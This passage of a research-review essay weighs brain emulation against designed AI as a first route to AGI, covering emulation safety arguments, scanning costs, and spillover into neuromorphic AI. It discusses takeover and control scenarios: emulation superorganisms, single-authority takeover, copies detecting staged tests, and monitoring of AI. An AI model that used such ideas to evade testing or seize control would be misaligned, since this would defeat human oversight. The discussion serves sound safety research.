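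But even a temporary delay can be valuable. Clancy notes that the few years von Neumann thought possible could matter a great deal if transformative AI is close. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also thinks public opposition has plausibly stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

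The 20-laboratory calculation also gives a reason to speed up safe technologies rather than slow down dangerous ones. Preventing a dangerous release requires every laboratory to hold back, whereas one funder can be enough to start a useful project. If 20 funders each had a 5 per cent chance of recognising the project's value, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would fund it. Sandberg adds that researchers welcome new money and fight threats to existing budgets. This advantage disappears if the new money comes out of somebody else's grant.

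Competition sometimes makes a technology safer without help from donors. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed in their first year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen argues that markets do this well when the danger to customers is obvious and immediate, and badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on other people. Extra money for protective technology is therefore likely to do more good in the second kind of case.

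### Proposals to speed up defence

In a 2023 essay, *My Techno-Optimism*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin set out a related approach, def/acc ("defensive acceleration"), which favours fast progress on technologies that protect people. *Beyond Defensive Technology* considers a stricter idea, technologies that would work only when used for defence. This could help with tools that an attacker might turn against others, but it would not settle the argument about missile shields, because a shield that stops a retaliatory strike is working defensively even if its owner fired first.

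Nielsen suggests an investment fund for protective technologies and a public database of AI safety incidents. Sandberg's proposals include vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Current screening compares orders with lists of known pathogens, and he wants methods that would also catch dangerous sequences missing from the lists.

His clearest example is encryption that quantum computers could not break. Powerful quantum computers would defeat nearly all the encryption now in use, and people have known this long enough to prepare replacements. This defence acts directly on the danger, hardly depends on guesses about society, and clearly needs to be ready before the computers are. But Google and the US National Security Agency are already working on it, so a small donor would probably add more by funding work they have left out.

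## Would brain emulation be a safer first route than designed AI?

In the example of routes A and B, B's better conditional odds were an assumption. Any such difference between emulation and designed AI needs an argument. That argument starts from the premise that emulation has arrived first. Whether it could arrive first, and what harm the research might do on the way, are separate questions.

In an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority believed that emulation would be a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports the poll but does not give the number of participants, the wording of the question or the share who disagreed. People who attend such a workshop are an unusual group and may have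 learned the arguments from one another, so their agreement is hardly evidence that emulation would be safer.

### Why copied people might be safer

The main argument for emulation as the safer first route is that an emulation would begin with the motives of the person whose brain was scanned. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presents joint work with Shulman and says that a designed AI might have a much wider range of motives than animals do, and that most ways of changing the world on a large scale would kill us. Although people disagree about a great deal, few want changes that would kill everyone.

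People also already know a lot about human psychology. Before anyone makes the first emulation, they could choose suitable candidates for scanning and design institutions that give emulations good reasons to behave well. It is much harder to prepare for an AI that hasn't been designed yet. Once an emulation was running, its operators could test it, restart it from a saved copy and test it again, and then give it a narrow, carefully chosen job.

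Emulations might also slow a race to build AI, in which competitors have a reason to neglect safety. Salamon notes that the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in a similar race had emulations that ran 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, it could fit 4,000 years of thinking into a four-year lead and use some of that time to make AI safe.

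Fast emulations could monitor later, less humanlike AI more closely, because the AI would seem slower to them. A day-long calculation would seem to take nearly three years to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. Salamon expects emulated researchers to do much more thinking for each unit of computing power, which would favour AI based on deep theory over AI that relies on enormous computers.

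### How human would an emulation be?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examined three supposed benefits of emulation: people would understand its performance better, it would inherit human values, and the takeoff (the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it) would be slower. He had doubts about all three, and *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises those doubts.

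Knowledge of human psychology is a good guide to how an emulation will behave, but a much poorer one once the emulation has been modified. Engineers, by contrast, can design AI to be easy to understand. Copying somebody's values may also take a more exact emulation than copying their ability to do a job, so a company might have useful emulated workers before it had faithful copies of anyone. Even a faithful copy would inherit human faults, and Bostrom was not sure that human nature is a good template for a very powerful mind.

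People would have strong reasons to modify emulations. Salamon compares the brain to badly organised computer code, which is hard to improve one part at a time. But experimenters could try many variations and copy any that worked. She also warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

An emulation might be less than human even if nobody meant to change it. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expects a cruder form of emulation to come before a perfect one and to produce a "distorted human-ish mind". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains how this could happen. Scientists understand how a brain cell responds to signals within milliseconds much better than how connections between cells change over hours and days. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for these slower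 changes might still be coherent, but its learning, emotions and personality would probably drift from the original's, much as they might in somebody who took a drug for years. The evidence is indirect. For example, sedatives called benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and common antidepressants alter how people process emotions.

Developers might use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge of the brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that this could produce something that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges. A short conversation would not reveal the problem. Finding a learning method that works is easier than finding the one people have, so each gap filled this way weakens the claim that the emulation is safe because it is human.

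Power might corrupt even a perfect copy. An emulation that could think very fast and improve itself would be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. No candidate's earlier life would show how they would behave in that position. Shulman suggests putting copies through staged situations while observing the software directly. Testers could repeat this with thousands of identical copies, so it would be a better test than any employer can give a job applicant, but it would fail if the copies could tell that a situation was staged.

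Copying also makes choosing the wrong person more serious. Suppose one candidate in 20 would abuse great power and testing can't identify which ones. If a government appointed 1,000 different people, about 50 would be dangerous, but the other 950 might be able to stop them. If it made 1,000 copies of one person, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none was dangerous and a 5 per cent chance that all were.

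### Competition among copies

Careful selection achieves little if less careful groups can soon make their own emulations. Shulman's 2010 paper explains why competition might then favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

The process could begin in ordinary workplaces. People do their best work for only part of the day, so an employer could save an emulation when it is working at its best, run a new copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. Most people would object to being deleted, but an emulation that cared only about the group's success, or thought of the next copy as itself, might not. Such attitudes are not very strange. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that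 a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

Owners would keep copying emulations as long as each copy earned more than the rent on its computer. Wages would eventually fall to the level of that rent, and a group that was even modestly more productive could outbid the others for computers. Emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run. Competition would also push owners to adopt changes that made emulations more productive but might make them insane or alter their values.

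A country could forbid all this but might soon fall behind. Shulman cites estimates that an economy run by emulations could double every few weeks. If two economies started at the same size, and one doubled every four weeks while the other doubled every eight, the first would be eight times as large as the second after 24 weeks.

A superorganism might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy an enemy completely, followed by retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would consider that a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its lost members with copies and might regard the loss as no worse than the routine deletion of its members.

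The features that make superorganisms dangerous could also help keep the peace. A government could staff its police with copies of one trusted person and replace each copy after a short period of work, before its loyalties changed. Shulman points out that such a force could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons, but could equally enforce a permanent tyranny.

Two rival states could use copied emulations as inspectors to verify a treaty. Each state would contribute inspectors to a joint team that could search both countries and warn the world of any violation. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and their operators would regularly reset them to an earlier saved state, so that neither side learned the other's secrets.

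Shulman concludes that emulation makes it easier for a single authority to take control of the world. That increases the danger of permanent rule by somebody with bad values and reduces the danger of unrestrained competition. He recommends shaping the first emulations through careful selection, testing and upbringing. This is sensible, but it depends on a careful group staying ahead long enough to set the rules, so it gives little reassurance about a close race.

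Testing and deleting copies would also be a serious moral problem if emulations had experiences. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Deleting thousands of copies to prevent changes of loyalty would reduce the first danger but increase the second. Salamon accepts that moral objections might rule out some of the controls she describes, in which case emulation would lose part of its advantage.

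### Fast processors and stolen computers

The danger from emulation may depend on when it arrives. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that it would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggest more tentatively that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may also be safer, because there would then be more emulations at the start. This would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

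Slow processors would also remove much of the benefit Salamon hoped for, since a short lead becomes thousands of years of thinking only if emulations run very fast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (powerful Nvidia AI chips), cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. At that speed, a four-year lead would give each emulation at most about 20 years of thinking, at a cost of roughly $0.7 billion to $2.8 billion.

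These figures are rough, and the post's author relied heavily on a language model to calculate them. If they are about right, they weaken both Shulman's warning and Salamon's hope. Emulations that cost tens to hundreds of times as much as human workers would not drive down wages or multiply without limit. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would take about 13 years to fall a hundredfold, which would give governments some time to react.

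Eckersley and Sandberg also think the safety of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time from theft, but it is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if processing time is easy to steal. A thief with a suitable emulation could use a stolen data centre to run a loyal workforce. At the computing requirements estimated in 2026, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could run between two and ten emulations, but it could run 100,000 if each needed only one chip.

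Security also affects how openly researchers should work. Eckersley and Sandberg expect open publication to make the technology safer if the computers that run emulations can be secured, but think it may increase the danger if those computers can't be secured. They point to some arguments that computers can be secured, and tentatively favour open science and freely available software. Following that recommendation would be very risky if they are wrong about security, because nobody can withdraw software once it is public.

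### The second transition

Bostrom's remaining doubt was that it is not clear why emulation should lead to a slower takeoff than AI, as he writes in a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced in *brain emulation*, an online collection of book extracts. One possible reason for a slower takeoff is that emulations would use computers less efficiently, so they would have less spare computing power to exploit. Another is that an AI might combine all available computers into one superior intellect, while emulations would surpass us only in speed and numbers.

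A slower takeoff would give people more time to keep control, but Bostrom thought it would also be more likely to end with several powers competing, which he regarded as bad. *Superintelligence 27* adds that emulation might instead advance abruptly. For example, an emulation could be almost useless as a worker until it was finished, and then be able to do nearly any job.

Even if the arrival of emulations went well, somebody would probably then build designed AI, which Bostrom considered the more powerful technology in the end. He called this later step the second transition. Salamon similarly argues that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so a world of emulations leads to AGI unless research stops for good. The risks of both transitions therefore count against emulation.

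If brain emulation came first, the later transition to AI could be safer than going straight to AI. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over us. If they were also cleverer than people, they might be better at working out how to control it. The group that led in emulation might also extend its lead and develop AI with little interference from rivals.

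Brain emulation might also be no safer than designed AI. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expects people with enhanced intelligence to get better at making AI powerful as well as making it safe, which would leave the world in a similar position. The same may be true of emulated researchers.

Suppose designed AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe if it comes first, so the chance of a good outcome is 70 per cent. Suppose also that emulation carries a 10 per cent risk if it comes first, and that designed AI follows later. The table shows how the overall chance of a good outcome on the emulation-first route depends on the risk from AI after emulation has arrived safely.

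| Risk from AI in the second transition | Chance that both transitions go well | Compared with designed AI first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% | 7 points worse |
| 20% | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 2 points better |
| 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 11 points better |

Emulation is by far the less dangerous of the two technologies, but putting it first only adds a danger if it does nothing to make AI safer. To break even, emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI from 30 per cent to about 22 per cent, or have a 26 per cent chance of safely preventing anyone from ever building designed AI. If the arrival of emulations were as risky as going straight to AI, the later transition to AI would have to be completely safe.

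Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the combined risk of both transitions is unclear. He thought the case for emulation was stronger for people who are pessimistic about humans learning to control AI. In the example, the transition to emulation carries a 10 per cent risk. If going straight to AI carried a 60 per cent risk, emulation would break even by reducing the risk of the later AI transition to about 56 per cent. If going straight to AI carried a 10 per cent risk, emulation could at best match it, and only by making the AI transition perfectly safe. People who agree about how dangerous emulation is and how much it would reduce the risk from AI can therefore still disagree about which technology should come first, if they differ on the risk of going straight to AI.

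### Views in 2026

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls the safety case for emulation weak. Its author does not think emulations are obviously more trustworthy than AI systems, because researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing the model. The author also doubts that an emulation would be a competitive starting point for building superintelligence, or that studying one would reveal much about human values that researchers could not learn more easily from living people and language models.

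Some of this assessment assumes that AGI already exists when the first emulation arrives, so it is weaker if emulation comes first. The comparison of trust still applies, and it is convincing for crude or modified emulations, which would have neither a normal human character nor a design that anyone fully understood. It is less convincing for a faithful copy, because people have long experience of judging one another's motives, while seeing an AI's internal workings does not necessarily reveal what it will do in a new situation.

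*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that a true emulation, meaning software that keeps behaving as a human would over long periods, "would be very helpful to humanity". Such a person might use greater speed and intelligence to end the danger from AI. The author accepts that an emulation could damage its own values while improving itself, or be corrupted by power, but expects AGI to wipe out humanity by default and so thinks the risk would probably be worth taking. The author objects instead to the partial emulations that researchers would have to produce first.

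## What would research toward brain emulation speed up?

Research toward brain emulation could speed up both emulation and neuromorphic AI, because both depend on knowledge of the brain. Bostrom calls this kind of link "technology coupling". A donor who wants emulation to come first therefore has to estimate how much a grant would speed up emulation and how much it would speed up neuromorphic AI, which may be more dangerous than designed AI.

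### Scanning and functional modelling

Emulating a brain involves two largely separate tasks. Scanning records the structure of a particular brain, above all which neurons (nerve cells) connect to which. Functional modelling works out the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that each is useless for emulating a particular brain without the other, even if the scan is perfect.

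Scanning destroys the brain, because technicians fix the tissue with chemicals after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, which helps determine how strongly one neuron affects another. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel to about 20 times its size. Light microscopes can then show the synapses (the junctions between neurons), and fluorescent labels can identify the molecules there.

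Functional modelling needs living cells because researchers must record neurons while an animal perceives and acts, or switch chosen neurons on and off to see how others respond. Slow changes in the connections between neurons are especially hard to study because only destructive methods show synapses in enough detail, so nobody can watch the same synapses change over days in an intact brain.

One way round this, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, would be to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways and then examine each one once. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be needed. Each batch of neurons would also take one to three months to mature. If people differ mainly in their wiring, learning the rules would be close to a one-time expense, but each emulated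 person would need a separate scan.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes. They contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the diarist's style very well but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

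### From worms to humans

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap was largely theoretical. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings of neurons now capture about 100 times as much data as they did then, and that maps of their wiring have improved at least as much. The table shows the state of the field in early 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete since the 1980s | Crawls in a simulated body but cannot learn |
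| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Several complete adult brains | Reproduces activity during feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | Parts of the brain only | 50,000 neurons from the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex | All 86 billion neurons, highly simplified and with guessed wiring |

The human model is much less impressive than its size suggests. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran it on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

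The worm is a better test of whether a wiring map is enough. Researchers have had its map for nearly 40 years, and a computer chip from the 1980s could have run several times as many simple model neurons as the worm has, but there is still no faithful emulation. The best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons when researchers hold it still, and less than a third when it crawls. Schons blames the lack of an emulation on this shortage of data. The data is especially hard to collect because the worm constantly twists.

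A further reason may be that neurons communicate in ways that no wiring map shows. At Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, Barry Bentley reported that synapses directly connect only about 1 per cent of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated. Correlation can arise through a chain of other neurons, so this doesn't prove that the rest communicate by other means. But he also noted that most receptors for the worm's chemical signals lie on cells that have no synapse from the cells releasing those signals.

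Scanning costs have fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of the original worm map at $16,500 a neuron and that of recent maps of larval zebrafish at roughly $100. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* extends the trend to about $1 by 2030. At $100 a neuron, a mouse map would cost $7 billion and a human map $8.6 trillion. At $1, they would cost $70 million and $86 billion. These figures are optimistic because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes than a young fish's.

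In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical foundation, estimated that a full map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for correcting errors. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. His plan relies on expansion microscopy, on proteins that give each neuron its own colour, and on PATHFINDER, a Google program that helps to check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of human work, the whole budget comes to less than $14 an hour, so his estimate depends on the coloured proteins removing most of the remaining checking.

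*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* bases its estimate for a human brain on a mouse brain, which 20 electron microscopes could image in about four years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost about $100 billion. Expansion microscopy with faster optics might reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined those optics with the necessary sample preparation, and the lower figure excludes correcting errors. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, so software has to do nearly all of the correction.

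The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons is increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars or less. Schons expects that a human brain emulation is "likely in the next few decades", but it may not be the kind Salamon and others hoped for. Schons's list of requirements includes changes in wiring with experience, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* interprets his projection as a generic human brain with fixed connections, which could not form lasting memories and would not be a copy of any particular person.

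Earlier forecasts varied even more. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought that scanning one could take a year and cost less than $100 million. A group there wanted a model that included glia, the brain's main class of cells besides neurons, and allowed 50 years for it. Much of the difference depends on which biological details an emulation needs, which Zanichelli and colleagues still list as an open question.

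### Can emulation come before advanced AI?

A few decades is a long time compared with many current forecasts of AGI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that AGI is probably 5 to 10 years away, and at most about 20, and concludes that emulation is unlikely to come first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers it more likely than not that AGI is over 20 years away, but admits that hardly anyone agrees. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, puts the chance that AGI takes over 20 years somewhat below half.

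These opinions imply very different chances for emulation. Suppose emulation would be ready in exactly 25 years, and designed AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. The left-hand column of the table gives the number of years within which designed AI has a 50% chance of arriving.

| Even chance of designed AI within | Emulation comes first if ready in 25 years | If ready in 24 years | If ready in 15 years |
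|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.1% | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| 10 years | 17.7% | 18.9% | 35.4% |
| 20 years | 42.0% | 43.5% | 59.5% |

Speeding up emulation by a year therefore adds between half a percentage point and one and a half points to its chance of coming first. In the middle row, if emulation were equally likely to take 15 or 35 years, its chance would be 22 per cent instead of 18, because arriving early raises the chance more than arriving late lowers it. The table treats the two dates as independent, but brain mapping depends heavily on AI for tracing neurons, so if AI progress stalled, progress on emulation would probably slow too. That makes the larger figures too high, unless governments stopped only the most advanced AI and still allowed the AI tools used in brain research.

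More money could probably bring emulation much sooner, since the field is so small. Fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts its funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. A $1 billion grant would be 10 to 50 times the field's annual funding, which looks like enough for a decade or more of progress. The right-hand column of the table shows how valuable ten years of progress would be.

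No grant is likely to bring emulation forward by the full ten years. More microscopes can run in parallel, but some steps have to happen in order. Researchers need a working model of how neurons learn before they can test an emulated mouse properly, and they need a convincing mouse emulation before they risk scanning a human brain, because the scan will destroy it. The same post estimates that even if AGI arrived tomorrow and solved the intellectual problems, these physical steps would take at least six months and quite possibly more than a year. It also predicts that spending on the scale of today's AI budgets would bring emulation forward meaningfully, but says such spending is unlikely before AGI.

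The Foresight Institute workshop took place because some people already thought AGI might be close. In its report, the case for a faster programme depends on whether AGI is not coming extremely soon, whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly, and whether that effort would avoid creating other risks. The third condition is the hardest to check.

### Why neuromorphic AI might arrive first

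Shulman warned in 2010 that brain scanning might make AI arrive sooner, citing the AI researcher Shane Legg. Bostrom went further in *Superintelligence*, arguing that even someone who thinks emulation is safer than designed AI might do better to promote designed AI, because a push for emulation could lead to neuromorphic AI, which he considered the most dangerous of the three.

Eth (2017) gives the reasons for that ranking in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. An AI based loosely on the brain would be messier than one engineers had designed from the start, so they would find it harder to give it the values they wanted. It also wouldn't be enough like a person to inherit compassion. Eth therefore expects safety to fall as AI becomes somewhat brain-like and to rise steeply only when it closely resembles a particular brain.

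Neuromorphic AI also looks easier to reach than emulation, because it needs only some general principles rather than the details of one brain, and engineers can fill any gaps with their own methods. At a 2019 workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, discussed whether this made emulation research dangerous. They concluded that the research might not help AI much, because copying the low-level behaviour of neurons need not reveal how intelligence works. Four years later, the Foresight Institute workshop reported "no consensus" on the question.

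Their reassurance depends on researchers being able to copy a brain without understanding it. Byrnes considers this totally impractical. He points out that the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed by simulating every transistor in the original machine, although any computer can run a program that follows the game's logic. If he is right, researchers will need to understand the methods of something as complicated as a brain to build a practical emulation of it, and other people could use that understanding too.

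### The argument from partial emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* turns this into an objection to almost the whole field. It defines a partial emulation as any software that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, or the knowledge needed to build such software. A partial emulation need not talk or think, and an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count.

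The author expects researchers to emulate some parts of the brain long before the whole, because other parts are harder to reach, slower to change or more complicated. AI developers could enlarge these early emulations and train them for other purposes. For example, someone who obtained a working emulation of a mouse's cortex could build a much larger version while its makers were still trying to emulate a human brain. The author considers faster AI progress a serious harm because they expect AGI to be fatal by default.

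On this view, solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems would do harm, and only solving the last few per cent would produce a trustworthy human mind. If a project that makes real progress has a one in 20 chance of finishing, then finishing would have to do more than 19 times as much good as stopping partway would do harm for the expected benefit to outweigh the expected harm.

The author doubts that secrecy would solve this, because one organisation is unlikely to manage such a large and varied project alone without leaks. Avoiding theory also seems unworkable. A team that refused to study how neurons learn would have to guess the missing parts or train software to supply them, which would show AI companies how to do the same.

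The evidence from history is weak, as the author accepts, because few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. The author thinks this is because neuroscience has not got very far, and that anyone close to a true emulation would have produced much more for AI to copy. A company called Flourish has raised $500 million and hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm", and Astera Neuro has a similar plan and similar funding. Their existence supports the claim that people would use such discoveries, but doesn't show that the discoveries would be better than what AI companies already have.

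The author allows several exceptions:

- An emulation that copied only the brain's electrical activity and could not learn might turn out to be both easy and useful.
- Mapping the brain's wiring without working out how it learns might do more good than harm, though the author only slightly believes this.
- Flourish or another group might discover the dangerous methods first without yet having turned them into a powerful AI. A rushed emulation project would then have little left to give away.
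- Partial emulations might be much harder for AI developers to use than the author thinks.

One commenter objected that AI companies are making rapid progress anyway, so leaks from brain research hardly matter. The author replied that this objection undermines the reason for wanting emulations. People hope that an emulated human could do something decisive that the companies' AI cannot. If so, the project must at some point put that ability into a computer, where others could copy it. This is a good reply to anyone who wants emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one to someone who wants them mainly for their trustworthiness.

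The same commenter also argued that progress on emulation is easier to check than progress on AI safety, since researchers can compare an emulated mouse with a real one. Easier checking might make a project more likely to finish, but it doesn't prevent others from obtaining a working mouse emulation.

### Mapping the wiring

Byrnes agrees that a project to build true human emulations would probably do harm. But in 2023 he argued that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, could make AI safer. His argument doesn't depend on anyone finishing an emulation, which he thinks is unlikely before AGI even with an enormous effort.

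He divides the brain into two parts. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning method, and that anyone who worked it out could build powerful AI with it. Older structures such as the hypothalamus contain the innate drives that make people care about one another. These structures consist of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing 3,000 would take three centuries. A wiring map would show which groups to study first, and the results might help people give an AI similarly decent motives.

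He expects the same map to add little to what AI developers could learn about the cortex. The cortex has a repeating structure, so small studies have already examined it in great detail, and there are tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex alone. A wiring map also shows a brain at only one moment. It might reveal what an animal has learned but not how it learns, and language models are already very good at using existing knowledge.

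The article's author wasn't persuaded. Many people have claimed that their work would help safety a great deal and speed up AI only slightly, and the author thinks the results have been bad. In the author's view, funders could not tell the good projects from the bad ones, so they should be as skeptical of such claims as they would be of a used-car dealer's. Byrnes replied that the standard of proof should be high but not impossible to meet, and that each argument still needs examining. He suggests asking whether building AGI would require the discovery anyway. If so, publishing it early gains little for safety. Knowledge of human drives passes this test, he says, because AI developers can build AGI without it.

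Byrnes's test is useful, but a map of the whole brain would include the cortex, so a donor who accepted his argument would have reason to pay for mapping the hypothalamus first. Timing is also a problem, because he hopes for a bare-bones human wiring map by about 2040, or after 2050 if money is short, and scientists might then need years to interpret it.

### Better probes

Eth recommends a different technology, nanoscale neural probes that would be small enough to record events inside living neurons and synapses. He doubts the 2008 roadmap's proposal to combine destructive scans with laboratory experiments, because cells can behave differently in a dish and much of the brain's processing happens at scales that current methods can't observe in a living brain. Probes are therefore probably essential for emulation but only helpful for neuromorphic AI, so developing them should favour emulation.

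Research toward brain emulation would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with designed AI, as Eth admits. He argues that the net effect could still be good, because emulation and neuromorphic AI share so much that they will probably arrive close together. A small push is more likely to change which of two technologies arrives first when the gap between them is small.

Whether probes make neuromorphic AI less likely to come first depends on how likely it was to begin with. Suppose probes would let emulation overtake in 20 per cent of the cases where neuromorphic AI would have come first, and would let neuromorphic AI overtake in 5 per cent of the cases where designed AI would have. If neuromorphic AI and designed AI each start with a 0.5 chance of coming first, neuromorphic AI loses 0.1 and gains 0.025, a net fall of 0.075. If neuromorphic AI starts at 0.1 and designed AI at 0.9, neuromorphic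 AI loses 0.02 and gains 0.045, so probes make it more likely to come first. The two effects balance at a starting chance of 0.2. Eth wrote before large language models, and if designed AI now has a long lead, his argument is weaker than it was in 2017.

### How far would $100 million advance AI?

None of these arguments says how large the spillover would be. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* tries to estimate it for a $100 million investment in emulation:

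days by which AI arrives sooner = 365 × (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (the investment ÷ one year's spending on relevant neuroscience)

The date of AGI doesn't appear in the formula because its two effects cancel out. If AGI is further away, neuroscience has more time to contribute, but $100 million funds a proportionally smaller share of the neuroscience done by then.

| | Low | Central | High |
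|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million ÷ yearly spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

For the first row, the post classifies 20 major innovations in AI. Neuroscience directly inspired two of them, the original idea of a neural network and a type of network for recognising images. It had a weak connection with five more and none with the other 13, including the transformer, the design behind current language models. This suggests that neuroscience's share was 20 per cent over the field's whole history, about 5 per cent over the past 15 years and almost nothing recently.

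The post also compares the $100–200 billion the world spends each year on AI research with the $2–4 billion, about 2 per cent as much, that it spends on neuroscience that deals with computation. It argues that if neuroscience contributed far more than that share, AI companies would be missing a bargain. But they may neglect research that takes decades to pay off, or whose results they can read for free. The money Flourish has raised also suggests that some investors think they have found a bargain.

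The second row is uncertain too. The post uses $1–2 billion a year for relevant neuroscience here, but elsewhere cites $0.5 billion for basic neuroscience. With the lower figure, $100 million would be 20 per cent of a year's spending, and the central estimate would rise to about 2.2 days.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats a dollar spent on emulation as an average dollar of neuroscience. According to the argument from partial emulations, this money is unusually useful to AI developers because it pays people to turn knowledge of the brain into working software. If it were ten times as useful as average, the central estimate would be about 8 days, and if it were 100 times as useful, about 11 weeks. Past averages are also a poor guide to rare breakthroughs. The post allows for one by assuming a 20 per cent chance each decade of a discovery that saves five years, which gives neuroscience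 a 10 per cent share of progress, as in the high column.

The estimate of a day and the warning about partial emulations therefore conflict less than they seem to. The article considers what happens if a project makes serious progress, while the post averages over many projects, most of which won't. A $100 million grant with a 1 per cent chance of bringing AI forward by a year would advance it by 3.7 days on average. Someone could accept that figure and still reject the grant because of the 1 per cent chance, especially if the grant had an even smaller chance of completing an emulation.

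### What each side would still fund

The article supports general neuroscience that might show how to raise human intelligence, and would accept some risk from better brain-computer interfaces if they could do the same. Byrnes would fund wiring maps and studies of the innate drives, but thinks the danger lies in discoveries about how the cortex learns. Eth would fund probes and AI safety research, and worries about neuroscience getting far ahead of the probes.

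Zanichelli and colleagues, whose report deliberately leaves out ethical and social questions, would start with worms, young fish and flies. They want to measure wiring, activity and chemistry in the same individual animals to find out which details an emulation needs. They would also develop cheaper ways to map mammals and to infer what a neuron does from its structure. This is a sensible order for anyone who wants emulation soon, since mistakes with a fly waste little time or money. But inferring function from structure is one of the steps that the article describes as most useful to AI developers.

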